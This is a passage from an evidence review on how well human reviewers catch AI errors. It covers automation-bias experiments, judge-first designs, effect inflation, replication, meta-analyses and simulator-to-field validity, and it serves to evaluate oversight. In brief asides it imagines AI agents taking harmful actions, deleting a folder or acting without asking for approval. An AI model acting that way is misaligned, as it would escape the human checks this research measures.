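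The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic, discriminatory one. Without AI they had slightly favoured women. With the fair AI that preference disappeared, and with the generic AI it turned into discrimination against women. The generic AI also led to discrimination against Italian applicants, while the fair AI didn't reduce bias by nationality. Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Its influence was modest, but it pushed in one direction over many decisions, which was enough to change who got the jobs and loans.

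These professionals had been told about the problem and still didn't act on it. One reason is that most of them would have earned more by following either AI in every case, so avoiding discrimination could cost them money. In follow-up interviews and workshops, thirteen participants put their company's interests before their own view of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's own summary, therefore calls for going beyond human checks.

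The study doesn't give a detection rate. Discrimination here is a pattern across choices, and a single choice of a German man over an Italian woman isn't necessarily an error. Testing whether oversight prevents this kind of harm requires comparing outcomes across groups of applicants, as Gaudeul and colleagues did.

### How much reviewers differ

If reviewers vary a lot, a result for one group may not hold for another. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under and with some university education. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst, which was randomly right or wrong, and could change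 their answer.

When the AI was wrong about the easier aircraft, the cadets switched to its answer in an estimated 8.3% of trials (95% interval 4.4% to 12.1%) and the public in 18.2% (15.0% to 21.3%). Cadets changed their answer more often when they read that the source had undergone extensive testing (8.5% of the time) than when they read that testing was still under way (4.6%).

These figures probably understate how many errors people missed, because the analysis appears to include trials in which the AI agreed with the person's first answer. The 702 members of the public each saw five easier aircraft, about 45% of them with AI advice. That makes roughly 1,580 trials with advice, close to the 1,592 in the analysis. Someone who misidentified an aircraft and kept that answer after the AI agreed would count as having rejected bad advice. This way of counting also makes it hard to interpret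 the finding that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, since many of those people were presumably right from the start.

The cadets' advantage is probably real, because the public had lower practice scores (52% correct against 77%) and this way of counting misses more failures among people who often start out wrong. The cause is less certain, because the study randomized the advice people got but not who went to West Point. More of the cadets were men and more studied science or engineering, and they took the test in 2025, three years after the public did. Kahn and colleagues adjust for sex, age, practice scores and familiarity with AI, but not for country or year, and they accept that they can't prove military training made the difference.

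There are also large differences within the general population. CU Boulder Today's *Think a human reviewer can catch an AI mistake?* (2026) describes a study in which nearly 4,000 people took a standard face recognition test and judged how alike faces look. Their judgments were compared with those of six facial recognition systems. People with higher test scores agreed with the systems at least 15% more often, depending on the system, according to Lucy Family Institute for Data & Society's *Is AI better at recognizing faces than you are?* David Dobolyi, who led the study, sensibly concludes that organisations should measure how good each reviewer is, just as they would measure a model.

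But a reviewer who judges faces the way the software does may be accurate overall and still miss the software's mistakes, because both get the same pairs wrong. Such a reviewer could add little protection, as with two human reviewers who tend to miss the same cases, though the study didn't test this.

Skill at the task isn't enough either. In *Simulated AFRS as decision-aids in face matching*, Carragher and Hancock (2022) made a simulated system err only on easy pairs of faces, which people judge with over 89% accuracy. Participants still often failed to correct the system's errors, and they overruled many of its correct decisions. In crowdsourced experiments, *Human Response to Decision Support in Face Matching* (2025) found that difficult pairs made people easier to mislead and less aware of how accurate the system was. A detection rate measured on easy cases will therefore tend to be too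 high for hard ones, where a second opinion matters most.

### Can lay people stand in for professionals?

Many researchers recruit members of the public because professionals are scarce and expensive. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) tested 150 people from an online panel on a simulated system for justice officials, and cited earlier work in which lay people and professionals behaved alike. DHInsights reports that in a study led by the psychologist Aranzazu Viñas, doctors failed to learn from the evidence that an AI had misclassified their patients, and did no better than lay participants in an earlier experiment by the same team.

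Other comparisons favour the specialists. Noyes (2025), in *A Forensic Facial Examiner and Professional Team Advantage*, tested 61 trained face examiners and 39 professional teams on 20 pairs of photographs in which one face wore a mask. Both groups outperformed untrained people, and the teams made the fewest errors. However, the test did not measure how well they check an AI's advice.

A plausible explanation for these differing results is that expertise helps when it bears directly on the error. Face examiners have learned which features to compare. The doctors' only clue was how often patients recovered with and without the treatment, and medical training helps less with that. A company therefore can't assume that its experts will do better than laypeople did in experiments, or that they will do equally well.

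Professionals may also rely on AI too little. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that radiologists gave an AI's predictions too little weight, and that on average the predictions didn't improve their performance. A test containing only wrong advice would make such radiologists look like excellent overseers.

### Having reviewers judge first

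One popular remedy is to make reviewers commit to an answer before they see the AI's. The rationale is that people who see the AI's answer first anchor on it and adjust too little. Psychologists call the extra step a cognitive forcing function because it forces people to think about the case themselves.

Early experiments suggested that people are less misled by an AI's mistakes when they make their own judgment before seeing its answer. Agudo and colleagues describe a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which people had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a dish. When the AI was wrong, people who had answered first did better and followed it less than those who saw its answer immediately, although neither group avoided automation bias completely. Agudo and colleagues then tested the idea with criminal cases. Participants read seven witness statements about a defendant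 and judged how likely the person was to be guilty, with support from an AI that was wrong. This support reduced accuracy, particularly when participants saw it before judging.

According to Neely, judging first did not improve the physicians' performance in the heart-sounds trial, and in the final block those who judged first were right 52% of the time, against 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. If the two groups were equal in size, each had 24 physicians, and the smallest difference the trial had 80% power to detect was slightly more than 0.8 standard deviations. So the trial is weak evidence that judging first does harm. But it does show that judging first can't be assumed to help with heart sounds just because it helped with carbohydrates.

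A face-matching experiment suggests how the remedy can fail. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, asked 86 lay people whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. The AI was right 92.5% of the time. In one condition its answer appeared together with the photographs. In another, people answered first and saw the AI's answer only if it contradicted theirs. Dividing the published percentages by the 7.5% of cases in which the AI was wrong gives the share of its errors that got through:

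| Share of the AI's wrong answers | AI's answer shown at once | Person judges first |
|---|---|---|
| Person saw the wrong answer and accepted it | 28% | 12% |
| Person had already made the same mistake, so no advice appeared | does not apply | 26% |
| Total that got through | 28% | 38% |

Judging first more than halved the share of the AI's wrong answers that people accepted after seeing them. But people had already made about a quarter of the AI's mistakes themselves. Because they agreed with the AI in those cases, nothing prompted them to look again, and more of the AI's errors got through in total. Judging first helped people when the AI was right, so overall accuracy didn't differ significantly (93.2% with judging first, 92.3% without). The AI alone would have scored 92.5%. Kokje and colleagues also tried letting another 80 people call up the advice only when they wanted it, which didn't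 significantly change overall accuracy either.

The remedy of judging first depends on the reviewer's own answer being good and its errors differing from the AI's. In the criminal cases used by Agudo and colleagues, all seven statements pointed the same way, so most people could presumably reach a sound judgment alone. The mismatched sounds and images in the last block of the heart-sounds trial would have made that much harder. If the reviewer makes the same error as the AI, the agreement may also make the reviewer more confident in it. The West Point experiment can't show whether judging first helps, because everyone in it did so, but it does show that some people will abandon an answer they have committed to when given wrong advice.

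Judging first does have a separate advantage for anyone collecting evidence, because it leaves a record of what the reviewer thought without the AI. A hospital could then count how often seeing the AI's answer led doctors to abandon a correct answer, how often it led them to correct a wrong one, and how often the doctor and the AI made the same mistake. The hospital would still have to establish the correct answers independently.

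### What these experiments have in common

The experiments differ in their subjects but share several features that limit what they can prove:

| Experiment | Cases per person | How often the AI was wrong | What participants stood to gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goulas and colleagues | 1 | always | €0.50 for charity |
| Gaudeul and colleagues | 12 | no right answer for each case | about €4 to €6, depending on their choices |
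| Kahn and colleagues (cadets) | 10 | about half the time | 0.1% of the points in a course |
| Kokje and colleagues (judge-first experiment) | 120 | 7.5% | about £9 an hour, with a bonus for the top 10% |

AI errors are far more frequent in these experiments than in most real use. Even the face-matching AI, the most accurate one tested, was wrong 75 times as often as the agents in the earlier example, which take one harmful action in a thousand. Short experiments need frequent errors to produce enough of them to measure, but how rare something is can affect how well people detect it.

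The tasks are also short. The cadets finished in a median of 12 minutes, too little time to get bored or to develop the trust that builds up over months of correct outputs. Participants often get no feedback, so they can't learn an AI's typical mistakes as an experienced reviewer might. Little depends on their answers, and no student failed a year because a teacher left the 5 in place.

Participants also know they are being studied, and they often know that the AI may be wrong. Kokje and colleagues told participants in the instructions that it could be. Neely argues that the heart-sounds result is therefore a warning for ordinary offices, because a claims assessor who approves an agent's output fifty times a day is unlikely to do better than physicians who know they are in an experiment. The argument is persuasive about attention, but the assessor may also know the system's weak spots, have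 a colleague to ask and risk losing a job over a bad mistake.

Frequent errors and the knowledge of being observed probably help people in experiments catch a larger share of errors than they would at work, while low stakes and unfamiliar tools probably make them catch a smaller share. Nobody has measured the net effect, so the miss rate in use could be higher or lower than the rate measured in the laboratory.

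The experiments also cover only part of what reviewers do. Kahn and colleagues point out that their design could detect only errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice. It couldn't detect errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the system gave no warning. For example, a radiologist might miss a bleed that the software didn't flag, or a programmer might fail to stop an agent that never asked for approval. The other experiments largely share this limit, since each shows participants an explicit answer from the AI.

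### What only an experiment can isolate

Despite these limits, experiments can answer some questions that no other evidence can. In a real school, an AI and a colleague would mark different students' work and make different mistakes. If teachers then corrected the AI less, nobody could tell whether they were deferring to it or its marks were better. Goulas and colleagues kept the work and the mistake identical and changed only whether the marking was labelled as an AI's or a colleague's. Donations of €0.50 per completed survey came to about €670 for all 1,339 teachers.

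Researchers can also plant errors that would be unethical outside the laboratory. A hospital, for example, would not let an AI be wrong about every patient to test whether its doctors noticed. Researchers also know the correct answers in advance, so they don't have to establish them afterwards.

Laboratory experiments are sometimes the only evidence available. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes an experiment in which people picked three of five job candidates, first without AI and then with recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. The researchers simulated the AI so they could control exactly how biased it was. Aylin Caliskan, the study's senior author, said that real hiring data are almost impossible to get because they are so sensitive.

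These strengths make experiments well suited to comparing designs and finding how oversight fails. A company could give half its reviewers one approval screen and the other half a different one, plant the same errors for both groups, and learn within days which screen leads reviewers to miss more of them. If reviewers miss plain errors even in a quiet room with a checklist, the company has good reason to change the design before anyone depends on it.

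## What meta-analyses and replications show about published effects

Published experiments tend to report differences that are larger than the true ones, especially when the experiments are small. A company that chooses an approval screen because a study of 40 people found a large benefit will probably see a smaller benefit. Researchers estimate the size of this gap through replications, which test an earlier claim with new, independent evidence, and meta-analyses, which statistically combine the results of many studies.

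### How small studies inflate effects

Suppose a new approval screen improves reviewers' scores by 0.2 standard deviations, and researchers test it with 20 people on the new screen and 20 on the old one. The standard error, which measures how far chance typically moves an estimate from the truth, is about √(2/20), or 0.32. An estimate is statistically significant only if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, which is about 0.62 here. An accurate estimate of 0.2 would therefore not be significant, and any statistically significant benefit would be at least three times the true effect.

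If 100 teams ran this experiment, about ten would get a significant result. Those ten estimates would average about 0.76 in size, nearly four times the true effect, and about one significant result in twenty would point in the wrong direction. If journals published mainly the significant results, readers would conclude that the average reviewer with the new screen does better than 78% of those with the old one, when the true figure is 58%. This is called effect inflation, and it can happen even if every team reports its numbers honestly and correctly.

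Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, set out how to calculate the average overstatement, which they call the exaggeration ratio, and the chance that a significant result has the wrong sign. Their method gives these figures for a true effect of 0.2:

| People per group | Smallest significant estimate | Power | Average overstatement when significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.62 | 10% | 3.8 times |
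| 50 | 0.39 | 17% | 2.5 times |
| 100 | 0.28 | 29% | 1.8 times |
| 394 | 0.14 | 80% | 1.1 times |

Even a large sample can produce an inflated estimate, because inflation depends on how large the true effect is compared with the standard error. Gelman and Carlin's main example is a survey of 2,972 people in which 56% of the most attractive parents' first-born children were girls, against 48% for other parents. Based on earlier research on sex ratios, Gelman and Carlin expected any true difference to be well under 1 percentage point. Even if it were a full point, a statistically significant result from this survey would overstate it eightfold on average and would have a 19% chance of having the wrong sign. An oversight experiment has the same problem if it uses a few hundred judgments to detect a change of 1 or 2 percentage points in the miss rate.

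Medical trials often have low power too, although Gelman and Carlin note that funders in medicine typically require a minimum level. *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage* (2020) estimated that the median power of a collection of randomised trials was only 13%, at which significant results overstate the effect by a factor of about 2.9. One likely reason for the low power is that researchers who must show adequate power when planning a trial are tempted to assume a large effect.

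The main weakness of the exaggeration ratio is that calculating it requires the true effect, which nobody knows. Gelman and Carlin advise using a plausible value from outside the study, but effects in the earlier literature may also be inflated. They originally recommended the calculation both before and after collecting data, but Lakens (2025), in *type s and m errors as rhetorical tool*, reports that Gelman later said he wouldn't use it in practice. The arithmetic of selection is still correct, but it is more useful as a warning against small studies than as a way to correct a particular result. Measuring how inflated published effects are requires repeating the studies.

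### Repeating 274 claims

The broadest recent replication attempt came from SCORE, a research programme funded by the US defence research agency DARPA. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo et al., 2026) reports attempts to replicate 274 positive claims from 164 papers, published between 2009 and 2018 in 54 journals across psychology, economics, business, education, political science and sociology. The replications had a median sample of 545, against 206 in the originals, and their median power to detect an effect of the original size was 99.6%, so most should have succeeded if the published effects had been accurate.

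The replications found a significant effect in the original direction for 55% of the claims, or 49% of the papers when each paper counts once. For about 10% of the papers, they found a significant effect in the opposite direction. The success rate ranged from 29% to 75% across 13 criteria for success. Regardless of the criterion, the median correlation (r) fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications.

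Tyner and colleagues point out that some decline was to be expected because they selected only positive results. This makes the comparison more relevant to a company choosing a safeguard, because the company will also pick designs that a published study found to work.

The fall in the correlation from 0.25 to 0.10 raises the sample needed to detect it with 80% power from about 123 participants to about 782. With two equal groups, these correlations correspond to differences of about 0.5 and 0.2 standard deviations. Researchers who trust the published 0.25 and recruit 123 people will have only about 20% power if the true correlation is 0.10. The significant results from such studies will average about 0.22, so a significant result will seem to confirm the inflated figure.

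All of these were social-science claims, and SCORE didn't set out to test research on human oversight. Applying the fall in effect size to oversight studies is a reasonable inference, because the methods are similar and the audits of sample sizes suggest that many studies of people using computers are smaller than the ones SCORE repeated. However, some recent oversight experiments are large, such as the one with 1,339 Greek teachers. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) also suggests that reforms over the last ten years may have made newer research more reliable than the papers SCORE examined. A company would be prudent to plan for an effect less than half the published size, but it shouldn't use that fraction to correct any particular study.

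Inflation also applies mainly to differences, not to levels. The finding that physicians missed about 42% of an AI's errors when it was always wrong didn't have to pass a significance test, so there is no reason to divide it by 2.5. (Selection could still affect it in another way, since a high miss rate makes a more interesting paper than a low one.)

Tyner and colleagues warn that even a successful replication can share the original's faulty measures or other design weaknesses, and so repeat a result that both teams misinterpret. For example, two laboratories might agree closely on how many errors people miss when the AI is wrong half the time, but that wouldn't show how many they miss when it is wrong once in a thousand cases.

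### An average over 106 experiments

Meta-analysis deals with small samples by pooling them. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 effects from 106 experiments, reported in 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. It included only experiments that measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. It expressed each effect as Hedges' g, the difference between two means in standard deviations, corrected for small samples.

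| People with AI, compared with | Average effect | 95% confidence interval | Range of about 95% of true effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| The better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 | −2.4 to 1.9 |
| People alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 | −0.6 to 1.9 |
| The AI alone | 0.30 | −0.03 to 0.62 | −3.7 to 4.3 |

(The last column is a rough calculation from the variances in the paper, and assumes that true effects follow a bell curve.)

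On average, AI helped people, but the human-AI pair did worse than the better of the two working alone. The same team's 2026 collection of studies with generative AI shows the same pattern, so it isn't confined to older systems.

The paper gives less attention to the comparison with the AI alone, but this comparison is closest to what oversight requires because it shows how adding a person changes the AI's performance. The average gain of 0.30 standard deviations wasn't statistically significant, and the effect depended heavily on who was better at the task. Adding people raised performance by 2.20 standard deviations when they were better than the AI, and lowered it by 0.53 when the AI was better. As AI systems overtake their reviewers at more tasks, more companies will be in the latter situation.

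That doesn't necessarily mean they should remove the reviewers. Most of these experiments scored overall accuracy, which counts a trivial mistake the same as a disastrous one. Vaccaro and colleagues accept that people may be worth including if they prevent rare but very serious errors, even if average accuracy falls somewhat. An average of accuracy scores can't show whether people do prevent such errors.

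### Why the average can't certify a design

The experiments disagree far more than chance would explain. For the comparison with the better partner, I², the share of the variation between results that doesn't come from sampling error, was 97.7%. The true effect therefore differs greatly from one arrangement to another. The confidence interval of −0.39 to −0.07 describes only the average effect, and more experiments would narrow it without reducing the differences between arrangements.

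Among the 315 effects that measured accuracy in decision tasks, 140 (44%) were positive, meaning the pair was more accurate than either partner alone. So the negative average also doesn't show that a particular design will perform badly.

Changing the task was enough to reverse the result in one study that Vaccaro and colleagues describe. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) gave people from the same participant pool different tasks, with the same interface and an AI that was 73% accurate. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, 4 points below the AI alone. In identifying birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI, 9 points above the better of the two alone. Averaging these differences gives a gain of 2.5 points, which hides the loss on the reviews and understates the gain on the birds.

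Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at judging when to trust it. That would explain the bird and hotel review results, but it is a hypothesis, and much of the variation remains unexplained. Knowing whether the human or the AI performs better alone therefore isn't enough to predict how a new design will perform.

A meta-analysis can also overstate an effect because the studies it combines do. Vaccaro and colleagues used two standard tests for publication bias, the tendency of journals and researchers to publish some results more readily than others. The tests check whether less precise studies report larger effects. Both tests found evidence of bias in the comparison with people alone, but neither did in the comparison with the better partner. Vaccaro and colleagues didn't correct for the bias, so the gain of 0.64 over people alone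 is probably too high. The difference between the comparisons would make sense if most researchers set out to show that AI helps people, since the unpublished results would then be the ones where it failed to help.

The negative figure may be slightly exaggerated. In each experiment, the baseline is whichever partner scored higher, and a partner sometimes scores higher by luck. This raises the baseline and makes the pair look worse, especially when people and the AI are about equally good.

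Research on explanations, which companies often add to help reviewers spot mistakes, shows the same gap between the average effect and the effect of a single design. *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) combined 33 comparisons with 5,083 participants. People who got AI advice with explanations outperformed people working alone by an average of 0.59 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.39 to 0.79). But the prediction interval, which estimates where the true effect in a new study would fall, ran from −0.54 to 1.71, so explained advice could still harm performance in the next system that uses it.

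In the 11 comparisons between AI advice with and without explanations, the explanations added only 0.07 (−0.15 to 0.30). The 0.59 therefore doesn't show that the explanations helped either, and a vendor who cited it in support of its explanations would be crediting them with the benefit of the advice.

### Did the experiments let people learn?

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, argue that the negative average partly reflects how researchers ran the experiments. They re-examined all 74 papers and found that the typical study had one session and no practice, with a median of 30 main trials across studies. Only 10 of the 74 had a feedback condition, in which participants saw the correct answer after each case and could learn when the AI tended to be wrong.

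Berger and colleagues then compared the effects from conditions with and without feedback. The intervals here are credible intervals, which contain the true value with 95% probability if the statistical model is right:

| Conditions | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) |
| AI gave explanations | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) |

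Feedback is associated with an estimated improvement of 0.34 overall (interval −0.01 to 0.69) and 0.60 when the AI also gave explanations (interval 0 to 0.94). A plausible reason for the second result is that an explanation can make a wrong answer sound convincing, and people may need to discover a few such mistakes before they learn which explanations to doubt.

But the estimate for feedback with explanations comes from only 24 of the 370 effects, and none of the 74 studies randomly assigned who got feedback. Studies that gave feedback may also have had easier tasks or more motivated participants, or differed in other ways. Berger and colleagues added to their analysis each characteristic that Vaccaro and colleagues had considered, and the direction of the results didn't change. That is reassuring, but it doesn't account for differences nobody recorded. They call their re-analysis "by no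 means definitive", which describes the evidence better than the word "crucial" in their title.

Even if feedback helps, many reviewers get little of it. Someone who approves an AI agent's action may never hear whether it caused harm, and Berger and colleagues warn that noisy or delayed feedback obstructs learning. Planted errors could help, because the company knows the correct answer and can tell the reviewer at once. A company could test whether this feedback works by giving only half its reviewers their results on planted errors. To detect a benefit of 0.34 standard deviations with 80% power, the test would need about 137 reviewers per group, and many more if 0.34 is inflated.

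### Replications of research on trust in algorithms

Several replications in this field address a related question, whether people are willing to use an algorithm at all. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) found that people lose confidence in an algorithm more quickly than in a human forecaster after seeing both make the same mistake. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found, by contrast, that people preferred algorithmic to human judgment. The findings may be compatible, since people who haven't seen an algorithm fail have less reason to avoid it. *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion* (Antoniou, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment, meaning one whose hypotheses and analysis plan were published before the data were seen. The experiment asked people to evaluate answers to economic questions and found no evidence of aversion to those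 from an algorithm. A safety case therefore can't simply assume that reviewers are naturally suspicious of AI or naturally defer to it.

*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018) found that people are more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they can adjust its answers, even slightly. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues, 2025) replicated this finding in a preregistered study with 280 participants and a different task, predicting how many bicycles people would rent in a given hour. When participants could change the model's prediction by up to 50 bicycles, 74% chose to use the model, compared with 51% when they could not change it. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about 9 to 37 percentage points, so the effect is probably real but its size is uncertain.

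Bohlen and colleagues also tested whether it helps to show people how the model works. Of those who saw charts of its logic, 64% chose to use it, compared with 60% of those who didn't see them. They conclude that transparency alone was insufficient, but the interval for this difference runs from about −11 to +18 percentage points, so a useful benefit remains possible. They calculate that a study would need about 1,300 to 2,000 participants to confirm an effect on accuracy as small as the one they saw.

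The replicated result concerns people's willingness to use a model, which isn't the same as skill in correcting it. Participants who could change the predictions freely were off by 100 bicycles on average, while the model's own average error was about 80. They did better than the groups with less freedom, in which some participants had refused to use the model, but their corrections seem to have made the predictions worse overall. A company could cite this replication as evidence that reviewers will accept an adjustable AI, but not as evidence that their adjustments make the AI safer.

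Experiments on public-sector decisions come closer to oversight. Participants received a prediction of a teacher's performance, from either an algorithm or a human expert, that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. The researchers found no evidence that participants followed the algorithm more than the expert, and their second experiment replicated this. In that experiment, participants were also more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, with no significant difference between the algorithm and the expert.

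This result differs from that of the Greek experiment, in which teachers corrected a harsh mark less if they thought it came from an AI, but the tasks were also different. Both results concern only the effect of the label, so people who defer equally to algorithms and experts may still follow a great deal of bad advice from both. The second public-sector experiment is also relevant to choosing planted errors. If reviewers accept wrong advice more readily when it fits a stereotype, a test that leaves out such cases will make them look better at catching errors than they are.

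### Missing data and unpublished plans

Reviewers' miss rates often can't be calculated from published averages. Suppose an AI is right 90% of the time, and people using it are also right 90% of the time. They might have accepted every answer, a miss rate of 100%, or they might have caught half of the errors and wrongly rejected one in eighteen correct answers. Only a record of each judgment would distinguish these cases. The same records would show how similar each person's judgments are to one another, which anyone planning a larger test needs to know.

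Researchers often don't share these records. Collins, who has worked on using AI to improve financial decisions, wanted to replicate promising experiments and emailed many researchers for their data and materials. About 20% replied within a day, sent what he needed and offered to help. Most of them worked in economics, management or business schools. Most of the other researchers never answered.

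According to the Center for Open Science, the SCORE teams found available data for only 24% of 600 social-science papers. Collins had the impression that sharing was even rarer in experiments on people and AI. Berger and colleagues, who coded all 74 papers in their re-analysis, also report little public data on individual participants. They could examine trial-to-trial learning in only three studies.

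Collins thinks the rules of the main conferences are partly to blame. CHI, for example, "strongly encouraged" researchers to provide supplementary materials but labelled that step optional. The Association for Computing Machinery, which publishes much of this research, recommended sharing but did not require it.

Sharing data and code makes it possible to find mistakes. SCORE teams reran the original analyses of 143 papers and got at least approximately the published result for 74%. The rate was 91% when the original data and code were available, but 38% when the teams had to rebuild the dataset from public sources. Some of that gap may exist because careful researchers are more willing to share.

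Different analysts can get different results from the same data. In another part of SCORE, at least five independent analysts examined the same question for each of 100 papers. Only 34% of their results fell within 0.05 standard deviations of the original, although 74% led to the same conclusion. A researcher who can choose among such analyses after seeing the results can report the most impressive one. Preregistration makes that choice visible. A registered report goes further because the journal agrees to publish the study based on its plan, before anyone knows whether the result will be significant.

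Some studies in this field follow good practice. Bohlen and colleagues preregistered their experiment and put their materials online. Vaccaro and colleagues preregistered their meta-analysis and released the data, which is why Berger's team could challenge their interpretation within two years. Vaccaro's team also recorded whether each experiment was preregistered, so their data should allow a count of preregistered experiments to compare with Collins's impression.

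Collins doubts that a wave of failed replications will come, because many of these experiments depend on custom models and software that are too expensive to rebuild. He expects practitioners to do the filtering instead, by trying ideas in their own products and dropping those that don't work. That may be enough for a design meant to speed people up, since a company soon notices if work gets slower. It is much less reliable for oversight, because the log records the approval of a harmful action like any other approval. If reviewers object less often after a screen is redesigned, it can also be hard to tell whether they are missing more errors or have less to object to.

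## Whether simulator and test results hold in real use

Suppose the company's reviewers catch 95% of the planted errors in a large, well-run test, and a second test with new reviewers gives the same result. Reviewers may still catch a different share during an ordinary working week. Simulator-to-field validity is how well performance in a simulated or staged test predicts performance in real use. Researchers have studied it for decades in driving and breast cancer screening, where they can observe the same people or the same cases in both settings.

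### Absolute and relative validity

Researchers who study driving distinguish two kinds of validity. A simulator has absolute validity if measurements taken in it match those taken on the road. It has relative validity if a change, such as drinking alcohol, has a similar effect in both, even if the measurements differ. An oversight test with absolute validity gives the miss rate that reviewers will have at work. A test with only relative validity still ranks designs correctly, so if reviewers miss fewer errors with screen A than with screen B in the test, they also do so at work.

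A claim that reviewers miss fewer than 5% of errors needs absolute validity. Relative validity is enough for choosing between two screens, and *Guiding Framework for Driver Assessment Using Driving Simulators* calls it sufficient for many applications. But a test could rank two screens correctly and still give miss rates of 5% and 10% when the rates at work are 30% and 40%.

A simulator can also be valid for one measure and not for another. In *Comparing treatment effects of oral THC on simulated and on-the-road driving performance*, researchers gave drivers a placebo or one of two doses of dronabinol, a form of the main active ingredient in cannabis. They then measured how much the drivers weaved within their lane, and how long they took to react when the car ahead changed speed:

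| Measure | Setting | Placebo | 10 mg | 20 mg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaving (cm) | Road | 19.6 | 21.0 | 22.1 |
| Weaving (cm) | Simulator | 20.3 | 21.1 | 23.3 |
| Reaction delay (seconds) | Road | 2.75 | 3.70 | 3.20 |
| Reaction delay (seconds) | Simulator | 2.29 | 2.41 | 2.73 |

Drivers reacted significantly faster in the simulator, by between 0.5 and 1.3 seconds depending on the dose. A similar gap would matter to a company whose reviewers have to stop an AI agent before it finishes deleting a folder. Reviewers who stop the agent in time in a simulator might still notice the problem in real use but act too late.

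For weaving, the difference between simulator and road wasn't statistically significant, which the researchers took as support for absolute validity. That support is weak because only about 20 drivers took part and, at the higher dose, the simulator figure was 1.2 cm above the road figure, about half the drug's whole effect on the road (2.5 cm). *Beyond Basics* gives the usual definition of absolute validity as the absence of a statistically significant difference between the two settings, which is easier to meet with fewer drivers. A company should instead follow the logic of a non-inferiority test and decide in advance how large a gap it can tolerate between test results and results in real use.

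The wider evidence on driving simulators is modest. *Beyond Basics* cites a study by Meuleners and Fraser in which 47 drivers followed a set route on the road and in a simulator. The study gave early support for relative validity. *Correspondence between Simulator and On-Road Drive Performance* concludes that simulators have limited absolute validity.

### The same mammograms in the laboratory and the clinic

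Breast cancer screening provides better evidence because hospitals keep the mammograms (breast X-rays), record what each radiologist decided, and later learn which women had cancer. Here, the detection rate is the share of women with cancer whom radiologists recall for more tests, and the false alarm rate is the share of women without cancer whom they recall. Both rates measure how well people find cancers, which is related to finding an AI's mistakes but isn't the same.

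Gur and colleagues asked nine experienced radiologists to take mammograms they had already read in the clinic and read them again in a laboratory. *The "laboratory" effect* (2008) reports that the radiologists performed significantly better in the clinic and differed less from each other there.

Test readings matched clinical readings more closely in *Screening Mammography* (Soh, Lee and colleagues, 2013), in which ten expert readers in Australia each re-read 200 of their own past cases in a laboratory. On a scale from 0 to 1, agreement between the two readings was 0.72 to 0.73 when readers could see the woman's earlier mammograms, and 0.69 when they couldn't. When five other readers read one set of cases twice under identical conditions, agreement between their own two readings was only 0.77, so the test matched the clinic about as closely as it could. Soh and colleagues suggest that clinical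 performance looked better in earlier studies because radiologists in the clinic had computer aids or extra images that the tests left out.

The Australian readers also seemed to find more cancers in the test than in the clinic, but the way the researchers chose the cases could explain this. A full set contained ten cancers that the reader had caught in the clinic and ten that the same reader had missed, which fixed the clinical detection rate at 50%. If some of those misses were due to chance, a second reading would probably raise the rate even if the setting made no difference.

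Two other studies show how much the agreement between test results and clinical performance depends on what the two settings have in common. Miglioretti, Ichikawa and colleagues (2017), in *Correlation Between Screening Mammography Interpretive Performance on a Test Set*, tested 83 American radiologists on sets of about 110 mammograms. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, had three Swedish radiologists read 758 old screening mammograms, half of them from women with cancer.

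| Comparison | Detection rate, test | Detection rate, clinic | False alarm rate, test | False alarm rate, clinic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Al-Bazzaz and colleagues: same mammograms, different readers | 81% | 61% | 33% | 2% |
| Miglioretti and colleagues: same mammograms, mostly different readers | 72–83% | 73–83% | 31–38% | 38–53% |
| Miglioretti and colleagues: same readers, different mammograms | 69% | 87% | 26% | 9% |

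The test mammograms were probably harder than ordinary ones, which may be why radiologists appear to do much worse on tests in the last row. Clinicians had wrongly recalled 38% to 53% of the healthy women in the test sets, against an average of 9% in the participants' everyday work. The researchers also scored the test against experts' opinions and the clinical work against cancer diagnoses. Detection rates were nearly equal when the mammograms were the same.

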